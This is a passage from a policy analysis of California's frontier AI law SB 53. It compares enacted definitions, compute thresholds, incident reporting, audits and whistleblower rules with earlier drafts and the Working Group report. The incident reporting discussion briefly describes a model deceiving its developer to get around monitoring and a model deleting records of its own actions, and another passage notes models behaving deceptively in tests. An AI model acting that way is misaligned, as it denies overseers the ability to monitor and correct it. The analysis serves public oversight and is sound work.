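| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight | Mostly narrower |
| Models | Any foundation model from a large developer | Frontier models only | Narrower |
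| Public information | No exclusion | Excluded | Narrower |
| Lawful federal activity | No exclusion | Excluded | Narrower |
| Lost value of shares | No exclusion | Does not count as property damage | Narrower |

The weapons clause stayed the same, apart from the change in the models it covered. The legislature also removed the separate term "dangerous capability" and moved its contents into the definition of catastrophic risk. The July version required the harm to involve a model's capacity to do one of the listed things, and the September version required the model to do it, but a disaster that met one test would usually meet the other.

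The change to the list of crimes had some odd results. California treats arson as a serious felony, so the July text would have covered an unsupervised model that tricked people into starting fires and destroyed $2 billion of property. Arson isn't on the September list, so the enacted definition might not apply unless either the fires killed people and the conduct amounted to murder, or the model had also evaded someone's control.

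The rule on shares can also decide whether an incident meets the damage threshold. Suppose an unsupervised cyberattack destroys $700 million of equipment and data, and the victim's shares then lose $600 million in value. The total is $1.3 billion, but only $700 million counts under the enacted law. The limit is sensible because share prices can fall sharply on bad news without comparable physical or financial damage.

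SB 53's exception for lawful federal activity is broad. If a federal agency lawfully used a frontier model in a cyber operation, the developer would not have to treat the resulting danger as a catastrophic risk, however large it was. SB 1047's definition of critical harm had no such exception.

The committee described most of these changes as responses to opponents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener made or agreed to other amendments while bargaining with industry in the last weeks before passage. The lower casualty threshold doesn't fit this pattern, because it widened the definition. It may have been a concession to the bill's supporters, but the committee left it out of its list of major changes and gave no reason for choosing 50.

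### Four invented incidents

The incidents below illustrate the effect of the changes. For each one, we assume that the developer and model are covered, that the risk was foreseeable and material, that the model made a material contribution, and that there were no other injuries or losses. The definition applies to the risk before an incident happens, so the question is whether a developer would have had to treat the possibility of such an incident as a catastrophic risk.

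| Incident | July text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent, which seriously injures 60 people | No | Yes |
| The same attack, but the same help was already online in a similar form | No | No |
| A person directs a model through a cyberattack that causes $2 billion of damage | Yes | No |
| An unsupervised model commits 600,000 thefts of $2,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion | Yes | Probably not |

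The September text is clearly wider in only one way, its lower casualty threshold. The nerve agent attack, with 60 serious injuries, meets the threshold of 50 but not the threshold of 100.

If the instructions were already online, neither text covers the attack. The July text excludes it only because 60 people are too few, and would have covered it with 120 serious injuries. The enacted law would exclude it even then, because the instructions were public. The developer would have to show that the online version was substantially similar to what the model provided, which would be difficult if the model had also corrected mistakes in it or answered the attacker's questions.

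The thefts are a less certain case. In July, the bill would have treated them as a "scheme, or course of conduct" and counted the total, but legislators deleted those words. Under the enacted law, each theft could be a separate incident of $2,000, far below $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that one malfunctioning model, running continuously, is a single incident with 600,000 victims. The law doesn't define "incident", so a court might accept this argument.

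That deletion excludes a plausible kind of disaster, in which an AI model does great damage through many small crimes. Software can repeat such crimes far more often than a person can. The Working Group had not asked for a single-incident rule.

The cyberattack is the most important of the four cases. The July version of SB 53 covered an attack if a model merely assisted, and SB 1047 would also have covered a human-directed attack if it hit critical infrastructure and the model had supplied precise instructions. The enacted law requires that the model act with no meaningful human oversight, but doesn't specify whose oversight counts. Read literally, it would let a criminal take an attack outside the definition by watching the model closely and approving each step. It is also unclear whether the definition covers an attack in which a person chooses the target and then lets the model work unsupervised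 for a day.

This change moved the definition away from the report. Bommasani and colleagues had classified AI-enabled hacking as malicious use, and the legislature's findings also mention malicious use and hacking. In September the Assembly committee still defended the list by pointing out that models can give attackers skills that once required a computer scientist, although the bill no longer covered a model that only gave those skills to a human attacker.

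## Did SB 53 drop the size threshold that the veto criticised?

No, SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold and covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, although Newsom had objected to regulating models by size and cost. The legislature dropped SB 1047's other test, that training had to cost more than $100 million, and added a test of the developer's revenue, which measures the size of the company.

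### Who the law covers

SB 53 divides developers into two tiers. Under the text in AGORA, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliates such as a parent company.

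Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers have to publish a frontier AI framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, so smaller developers tell the public much less about severe dangers.

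SB 53 fixed a defect in SB 1047 by dropping the cost test, which would have let a model fall outside the law just because computing got cheaper.

SB 53 is also less strict on companies that adapt other developers' models. SB 1047 set a lower compute threshold for fine-tuning, but under SB 53 a company becomes a frontier developer only if the computing power it uses itself meets the full threshold. A start-up that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power has no duties under the law.

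The law also excludes specialised models, because a frontier model must be a foundation model, with broad training data and general output. A model trained only on viral genomes would probably not qualify, however much compute its developer used. The "smaller, specialized models" Newsom had warned about therefore fall outside SB 53 because of both their size and their specialisation.

### The Working Group's advice on thresholds

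A threshold compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts extra duties on whoever exceeds it. Bommasani and colleagues described four kinds that could apply to AI developers, each with a precedent from another field:

| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping US workplace injury logs |
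| Cost | Training compute | Under the Clean Air Act, some facilities need a permit if they emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU law puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users |

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy mainly advised choosing the kind of threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. For example, a legislature could use head count or revenue to spare start-ups, or tests of what a model can do to prevent misuse.

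They also gave three practical criteria. The first is when anyone can know the quantity, since a developer cannot follow a rule about training data if it learns only after release that the rule applied. The second is how easily people can measure the quantity and agree on the result. The third is whether outsiders can check it.

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it. Outsiders can check it only if they run or monitor the computers used for training. Tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to the actual risk, and outsiders can repeat them, but the results come after training and people may not agree on which tests to trust. The number of users becomes known even later, and a developer that releases its model weights may never learn it.

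Bommasani and colleagues concluded that policymakers should not base thresholds on compute alone. Compute is a poor guide to risk because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. Models that work with different kinds of data, such as text and images, also need very different amounts of compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. If lawmakers used compute at all, the group thought, it might work best as a first filter, an easy way to find developers that deserve a closer look. Commenters on this part of the draft agreed that compute thresholds had significant flaws, but some thought them necessary anyway and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly.

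SB 53 only partly follows this advice. In the lower tier, only compute separates frontier models from other foundation models. The upper tier adds a revenue test, but a company's revenue doesn't indicate how dangerous its model is.

The law does have something like a second step, based on risk. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does if they could. Companies selected by the compute threshold must therefore look for danger, and what they do next depends on the results of their own tests. This is a fair use of compute as a first filter, but SB 1047 also applied a compute threshold before assessing risk, and Newsom objected to it.

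The group cited the EU's AI Act as a more flexible example. The Act sets a default threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, but lets the regulator also consider other evidence, such as test results or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a risky model below the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this passage and named the EU law as one of SB 53's inspirations. SB 53 gives no California official a similar power to apply the law to a model below the threshold.

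### The three criteria in the statute

The report's influence on SB 53's operative text is clearest in the three practical criteria. Each year the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's IT projects, must recommend whether to change the definitions that determine whom the law covers. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how complex it is to work this out, and the "external verifiability" of the answer.

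These are the group's criteria in the same order, and the third has the same name. They were in the bill by 8 July 2025, three weeks after the final report. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published on 9 July, credited the Working Group's recommendations for the new provisions. The Assembly committee then quoted the group's sentence about the criteria in its July analysis. The evidence that the group influenced the bill is much stronger for these criteria than for the definition of catastrophic risk.

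The legislature turned the criteria into preferences, telling the department to aim for definitions that allow earlier and simpler decisions and that outsiders can verify. The preferences for early and simple decisions favour compute. Nobody can run a capability test until the model exists, so it can't give an early answer. The department may therefore find it hard to recommend moving away from compute, which Bommasani and colleagues said not to use alone.

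SB 53 does poorly on the third criterion. It does not require developers to disclose a model's training compute, so a developer with a model near the threshold decides for itself whether the law applies, and the public cannot check. The group had warned about this, citing an earlier AI policy in New York as evidence that a rule may achieve little if companies decide on their own whether it covers them. The problem is probably minor for the largest developers, whose newest models are likely to be well past the threshold, but it could matter a good deal for developers just behind them.

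### The revenue test

The 8 July text had no revenue test, so anyone who had trained a foundation model above the compute threshold was a "large developer". On 16 July the Assembly committee proposed adding a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By 5 September the minimum was $500 million, and the committee listed the increase among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

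The September amendments also created the lower tier. Under the committee's July proposal, a company below the revenue minimum would have had none of a large developer's duties. The table shows the effect on three invented companies, each of which has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Company's annual revenue | 8 July text | Committee's July proposal | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
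| $50 million | Full duties | None | Basic duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Basic duties |
| $800 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The final deal was therefore only partly a retreat. It reduced the duties of mid-sized companies but imposed some on the smallest companies, which the July proposal would have exempted.

Bommasani and colleagues had called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". Small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, so a test of company size may miss them. It may also catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. But in the same chapter, they accepted using revenue or head count to protect start-ups.

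The two pieces of advice are compatible if revenue is used only to decide which companies can afford the paperwork and another test identifies the models worth worrying about. SB 53 roughly follows this plan. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties unless it trains a model above the compute threshold, which largely solves the problem of a revenue test covering companies in other industries.

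SB 53 does not solve the problem of small companies with powerful models. In its findings, the legislature says the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but the revenue test also spares small companies at the frontier. Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion from investors and trains the most capable model in the world before selling anything. Money from investors is not revenue, so the laboratory would not have to publish a framework or any assessment of catastrophic risk. If its revenue reached $600 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer in 2028.

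A company that can pay for 10^26 operations can almost certainly afford to write a safety document. Spending on compute would be a better measure of its resources than revenue. The Department of Technology could recommend switching to that measure, because it is instructed to make the upper tier fit "well-resourced" developers and is not required to define that tier by revenue.

### A model just under the threshold

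Engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. For each token, training uses each parameter in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model.

An invented model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would need about

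6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is 4% below California's threshold, so the developer would have no duties under SB 53, although the model would be far above the EU's default threshold of 10^25.

SB 53 also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening whatever led to success on attempted tasks. If the developer used another 5% of the original compute on reinforcement learning, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 × 1.05 = 1.008 × 10^26, just over the threshold. A developer that had planned this from the start would have been a frontier developer as soon as training began, because the law includes compute that the developer intends to use.

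SB 53 includes "computing for" reinforcement learning but does not specify whether that covers generating the attempts the model learns from. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from them takes about six. Our model has 4 × 10^24 operations left before it reaches the threshold. If both steps count, it gets there after 4 × 10^24 / (8 × 4 × 10^11) = 1.25 trillion tokens of attempts. If only the learning counts, it takes about 1.67 trillion. Between those two totals, engineers acting in good faith could disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold.

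If a second company downloads the model and does the extra training, the combined compute makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used enough to be a frontier developer. On a literal reading of the law, nobody then has any duties for that model. The drafters probably did not intend this.

The threshold also does not count the computing that a model uses to answer questions after training, even if that computing makes the model more dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues noted that developers were increasingly improving models' answers by letting the models work on them for longer.

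The fixed threshold could become both too broad and too narrow over time. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) pointed out that more models could cross it as computing improves and investment continues. At the fourfold yearly growth the Working Group reported for leading models, a developer using 3 × 10^25 operations one year would cross the threshold the next, with 1.2 × 10^26. But if better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability, a model that once took 1.5 × 10^26 operations would take only 7.5 × 10^25, and its developer could build it without any duties under SB 53.

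Moving the threshold in either direction has drawbacks. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warned that too broad a definition would impose unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models. That burden is smaller under SB 53 than it would have been under SB 1047, because SB 53 imposes lighter duties.

### Small distilled models

Distilled models can be far below the threshold. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^23 operations, less than half a percent of the threshold. Generating the text takes another 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 operations, which brings the total to about 8.5% of the threshold.

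The distilled model's total would be much higher if it included the large model's training. But SB 53 adds earlier and later training together when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model", and a distilled model with new weights is more naturally read as a separate model than as a modified version of the large one.

The small model would fall outside the law even if a large frontier developer had made it, because the framework and the risk assessments only have to cover frontier models. But under the bill's 8 July text, as described by the Assembly committee, the compute threshold determined which *companies* were covered, and their duties extended to all their foundation models. A company could leave some models out of its safety protocol on the ground that they posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to explain how it chose them.

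Under the July version of the bill, a distilled model from a leading laboratory would have been covered unless the company explained why it was safe to leave out. In September, legislators excluded every foundation model below the compute threshold, another change that the committee attributed to opponents' concerns. This moved SB 53 closer to the flaw that Newsom had found in SB 1047. The enacted law encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models.

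How much this matters depends on what distillation preserves. A small model is usually less capable than the one it learned from, so an assessment of the large model may give a rough upper limit on the small one's danger. That limit is unreliable if the small model keeps a dangerous skill but loses the large model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

### The Attorney General's lost power

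Under the July text of SB 53, the Attorney General would have defined "large developer" by regulation from 2027 and updated the definition every year. The definition could have replaced the compute threshold with a test based on model capabilities or a company's finances.

Under the July bill, the Attorney General could not have added less well-resourced developers, or those significantly behind the frontier, without a new law. But if such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to report this promptly to the legislature and propose a way to manage it. This reporting duty was the part of the July bill that best addressed Newsom's concern about smaller models.

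The September amendments removed both the power and the duty to report. The Department of Technology now gives advice, and only the legislature can change the definitions. According to the findings in AGORA, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and the state may then need more legislation. SB 53 does not require any official to monitor whether these models have come to pose that risk.

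There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to elected legislators, and companies can plan more easily if an official cannot redefine their duties every year. But legislation is slower. SB 53 took almost nine months to pass and another three to take effect. If the legislature acted on a January 2027 recommendation at the same pace, the new definition would apply from January 2028.

Newsom had insisted that any framework keep pace with the technology, and Bommasani and colleagues wanted a way to change both the number in a threshold and the quantity it measures. Under SB 53, the department can only recommend such changes, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state adjust the compute threshold by regulation.

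### The first yearly review

The review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk", so the law schedules no review of the 50-person threshold, the $1 billion figure or the list of dangerous acts. The legislature can amend these at any time, but no one is required to tell it when they become outdated.

The department's instructions are also about keeping up with the frontier. It must recommend a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and it must follow any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes. So it could easily recommend a higher compute threshold or a capability test for leading models, but it would have more trouble recommending that the law cover a small, dangerous model far from the frontier.

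The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. On its review page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions but said it would consider only those received before 1 June 2026. The department must still assess recent evidence itself. In August 2026, the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the deadline but no completed report.

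Scott Singer, one of the two lead writers of the California report, was also lead writer of a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The guide, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), named the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that would shape how California manages AI risks for years.

Separate recommendations from the Government Operations Agency could make the size threshold less important. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, announced the recommendations, which included state safety standards for all AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. Standards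 for all AI companies would cover the small developers that SB 53 leaves out, but would also reopen the question of how much a start-up with a harmless model should have to do.

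## Which reporting and verification proposals reached SB 53?

Most of the Working Group's proposals on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblowers reached SB 53 in some form, but its proposals for independent checks mostly did not. Legislators removed audits from the bill and never added legal protection for outside researchers. In the table, the July column combines the 8 July text with the amendments Wiener accepted for the 16 July committee hearing.

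| Instrument | Report's proposal | July 2025 text | Enacted law | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Tell the public about safety and security practices | Publish a protocol in "specific detail" | Publish a framework and comply with it | Detail about tests and shutdown |
| Report on each new model | Publish test results and the terms of outside testing | Results, reasons for release, terms of outside testing | Summaries of assessments and results | Reasons for release, terms of outside testing |
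| Risks from internal use | Oversee models inside the company too | Publish all assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state | Public access |
| Incident reporting | Start narrow, revise often, combine mandatory and voluntary reports | Five kinds of event | Four kinds, three of which require actual harm | Early warnings |
| Third-party evaluation | Independent assessment and a safe harbour for researchers | Yearly audits from 2030 | Disclose any outside involvement | Audits |
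| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for certain risks | Contractors and most employees |

Most of the losses came in the amendments of 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described these amendments as a response to opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

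### Frameworks and reports on new models

The enacted text in AGORA requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. They include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company then applies, the security of unreleased model weights, and the review before a release. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a company can comply with a weak framework.

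The report's evidence helped bring thresholds into the bill. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report's passages on two company safety documents, one from Google and one from OpenAI. Both companies described danger in terms of thresholds, while the bill required information only about testing procedures. Wiener agreed to add thresholds, and a shorter version of the addition remained in the bill after September.

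The July text would have required more detail. A developer would have had to state what it would do when a model reached each threshold, how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments, and whether it could promptly shut down the copies it controlled.

The enacted law is clearer than the July text about whether a company must keep its own commitments. The July text required a developer to "implement" its protocol, which arguably meant the same thing. The enacted law adds "comply with" and makes a company's breach of its own framework a ground for a civil penalty.

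This gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model for at least four weeks, and another promises to consider outside expertise where appropriate. If both release a model after two weeks of outside testing, only the first has clearly broken the law. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this problem by letting a court compare a developer's protocol with those of its rivals. SB 53 doesn't provide for that comparison, and a developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

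The reports on new models lost two provisions that closely followed the Working Group's advice. The July text required developers to explain why they had decided to release a model. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's co-sponsors, told the Assembly committee that this rule was based on the passage where Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to disclose their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The July text also required developers to disclose how much access outside testers had before release, whether the testers were independent, and what limits the company had placed on them. The report had recommended nearly the same list.

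The final law includes neither provision. It requires a large frontier developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the other steps it took under its framework, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could probably satisfy that last requirement by naming a testing firm, without revealing how little access the firm had. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only seven basic items, including their web address.

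Developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted to drop the duty to justify redactions, but the legislature kept it. However, it weakened the ban on materially false or misleading statements by exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

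Much of this was already normal practice at the leading companies. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that it and other developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already had similar policies. It argued that without the law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

### Assessments of internal use

AI companies use their newest models internally, such as for writing software, before outsiders can examine them. Bommasani and colleagues considered oversight critical at this stage too, since some models had behaved deceptively in tests. They pointed to biosecurity, where rules govern research inside a laboratory even if the laboratory never releases a product.

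The July text would have required developers to publish on their websites all assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, with redactions where necessary. The enacted law instead requires large frontier developers to send summaries of these assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the agency. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to see them.

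The three business groups objected even to this, calling quarterly reports unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the state. They also argued that the Working Group had cautioned against "this level of disclosure". The passage they quoted does not support their objection. It advises care with "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities", but it also endorses publishing general information about risks, and the Working Group had accepted confidential reports to the government.

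A better compromise would have been to publish a general account and send the sensitive details to the state. As it is, even legislators may not learn much from the summaries of internal use, because the law expressly lets Cal OES and the Attorney General forward them incident reports and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention the summaries. Cal OES's yearly public-safety report doesn't have to cover the summaries either.

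### What counts as a critical safety incident

Bommasani and colleagues modelled their reporting proposal on systems in other fields. American doctors and patients report bad reactions after vaccinations, and pilots can report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA. Such reports can alert regulators to dangers that nobody thought to list in advance. Reporting burdens a company only when something goes wrong.

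The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advised starting incident reporting with a "tightly defined set of harms", because earlier systems with broad criteria had collected so many trivial reports that the important ones were hard to find. Agencies would then review the reports often and update the criteria. Developers would have to report, while users could do so voluntarily.

SB 53 follows the Working Group's advice on who should report. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, and any member of the public may also report them. Cal OES must review the developers' reports and may review the public's. The committee quoted the Working Group's recommendation when it explained this arrangement, which shows that the recommendation influenced the bill.

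The definition of an incident changed a great deal over the summer:

| Event | July text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, alters them or steals them | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| A developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
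| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always reportable | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not included |

The change on stolen weights matters most. A thief who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot take the copy back. If a developer discovered on 1 March that someone had stolen its model, and the thieves used it on 1 December in an attack that injured people, the July text would have required the developer to report the theft by 16 March. Under the enacted law, the developer would have no duty to report until it discovered, on 1 December or later, that the theft had led to the injuries.

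SB 1047's 72-hour reporting rule for stolen weights did not depend on any injury.

The law also leaves unclear when a catastrophic risk has "materialised". For example, a model might give expert help with a chemical attack that kills 20 people and injures nobody else. One could say the risk materialised, because the attack was of a dangerous kind and could have killed many more people, or that it didn't, because the casualties were well below the law's threshold.

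Deception is the only event on the final list that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed. The exception for tests is sensible, since researchers often set up situations to see whether a model will deceive them, and reporting every result would give the state more reports than it could handle. But the developer also has to judge whether the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that finds its model deleting records of its own actions might reasonably attribute this to a minor fault and tell no one outside the company.

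### Does the definition suit an early-warning system?

The Assembly committee wrote in September that SB 53's reporting system aimed to identify potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", but amendments to the bill limited most of the reports to cases in which somebody had already been hurt.

The legislature could defend its narrow definition by citing the report, since Bommasani and colleagues had recommended a narrow start and used the word "harms". They also warned that investigating reports is expensive, citing an estimate that the federal system for mandatory cyber incident reports would cost billions of dollars to run over ten years. A narrow definition keeps the work affordable for a state agency.

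But a definition can be narrow without requiring an injury. The July wording on model weights was too broad because it covered any unauthorised access, perhaps even by an employee who opened the wrong folder. A rule limited to confirmed thefts would have produced few reports, most of them important. The California report mentioned near misses among the things that reporting systems in other fields collect.

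A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The Assembly committee added this faster deadline in July, after noting that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill, gave developers only 72 hours to report any incident.

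The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Read literally, it does not cover a stolen model that is about to cause its first injury. The committee gave the example of a developer that discovers its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon. Under the July text, the developer might have had to report this because the model had reached a danger threshold. Under the final text, if nobody has released the weapon, there may be no harm yet and so no incident. The law therefore adds little in the case where speed matters most, although a responsible company would surely call the police anyway.

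Business groups complained instead that 15 days might be too short for a company to learn all the facts. The enacted law largely addresses this by allowing developers to amend their reports later.

SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its civil penalty applies only to large ones. A developer with $300 million in revenue that conceals an incident would violate SB 53 but not face that penalty.

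Only a new law can change the definition, because no state agency has the authority to revise it. Cal OES can make rules only to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard, and the Department of Technology's yearly review covers other terms. SB 53 differs in this from the report, which recommended frequent revision and suggested giving agencies enough authority to widen the criteria.

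From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. These reports will contain little about near misses, because developers don't have to report them. Anonymisation may also remove much of the information about other incidents. If there is only one incident in a year, the agency can hardly describe it without revealing which of a handful of companies was involved.

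Bommasani and colleagues also suggested letting agencies share anonymised findings with other developers, since models from different companies often have the same weaknesses. SB 53 lists the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients of incident reports, but does not list any companies.

### Audits and outside researchers

Bommasani and colleagues distinguished outside evaluators from contractors a developer hires to test its models. Outside evaluators are far more numerous and more varied, and they have no commercial tie to the company. Their main obstacle is often that many companies' terms of service prohibit some kinds of safety research, so a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may lose access to the model or face legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, which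 would protect research in the public interest from such consequences.

The report supported a safe harbour similar to existing protections for people who look for security flaws in software. Neither the July text nor the enacted law includes one. Its absence is harder to justify than the removal of audits, because a safe harbour would have cost the state little and would not have required anyone to build an auditing industry.

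The 8 July bill did not require audits either. The Assembly committee added them for the 16 July hearing, citing the Working Group's support for independent assessment. From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine this. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a short summary, and the developer would have kept the full report for five years. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026.

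The audit requirement was to take effect late because AI auditing was a young field without agreed standards, as several people who commented on the Working Group's draft had pointed out. The committee thought a firm date would encourage companies to enter the auditing market, but legislators removed the requirement in September.

These audits would have provided only part of what the report recommended. An auditor would have checked whether a company kept its promises, not whether its models were dangerous, and the company would have chosen and paid the auditor. By the report's standard, that is closer to contract work than to fully independent evaluation. Still, an auditor with access to internal records could have found broken promises that outsiders could not see. Under the enacted law, only the company's own staff are well placed to find them.

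Only disclosure requirements remain. A company must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties, and must mention any third-party involvement when it releases a model. It can comply by reporting that it used none.

The law's findings also copy wording from the report but leave out two references to verification. The report's sixth principle lists three main ways to increase transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and sharing information with the public. The legislature copied this principle almost word for word as finding (h) but left out "third-party evaluations". It also copied part of the fifth principle, on the benefits of transparency, without the closing phrase "as part of a trust-but-verify approach".

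The words about evaluations were already missing from the bill on 8 July, before the committee added the audits, so they were not deleted when the audits were removed. The committee did not restore them. Their omission fits a decision, made early in the summer, to leave outside verification out of the bill. The committee reversed that decision by adding the audits, which stayed in the bill for less than two months.

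### Whistleblowers

The Working Group set out choices on whistleblower protections more than it made firm recommendations. It thought protecting contractors would improve accountability but raise developers' costs, because they would need extra reporting channels. It was more definite about what people should be able to report, and suggested that policymakers consider protecting a broader range of reports. Existing protections often cover only reports of violations of the law, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

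The July version of SB 53 defined "employee" broadly, including contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk, as well as board members and corporate officers. It also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that helped them assess such risks.

The enacted law protects whistleblowers only if they are a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Assembly committee acknowledged that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, lost their protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer who trains models but has no formal safety role probably does not qualify, even though they may be the first to notice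 a problem.

The range of concerns a protected employee can report also narrowed. In July, the employee needed only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. Now the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts the public in "specific and substantial danger".

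California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53, and a large frontier developer now violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework. This solves the problem in the Working Group's example for ordinary employees at the largest companies. A gap remains for dangers that break no rule, because SB 53 protects safety specialists who report them to the Attorney General but not other employees who do the same.

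The law gives fairly strong protection to the employees it covers. If an employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on any investigation.

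SB 53 protects employees who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Its list of recipients does not include journalists, outside evaluators, or Cal OES, although Cal OES receives the incident reports.

The business groups opposed even the narrower version, arguing that existing law was enough and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, particularly in research, where experts often disagree about what is risky. Because of that disagreement, a rule limited to clear violations would also miss a lot.

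SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which covers all foundation models, not only frontier models, and includes thefts of model weights that damage property without injuring anyone. An employee can therefore be responsible for managing the risk of a "critical safety incident" that the company has no duty to report to Cal OES. This mismatch looks like a remnant of an earlier draft, but the law contains no explanation for it.

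### The first year
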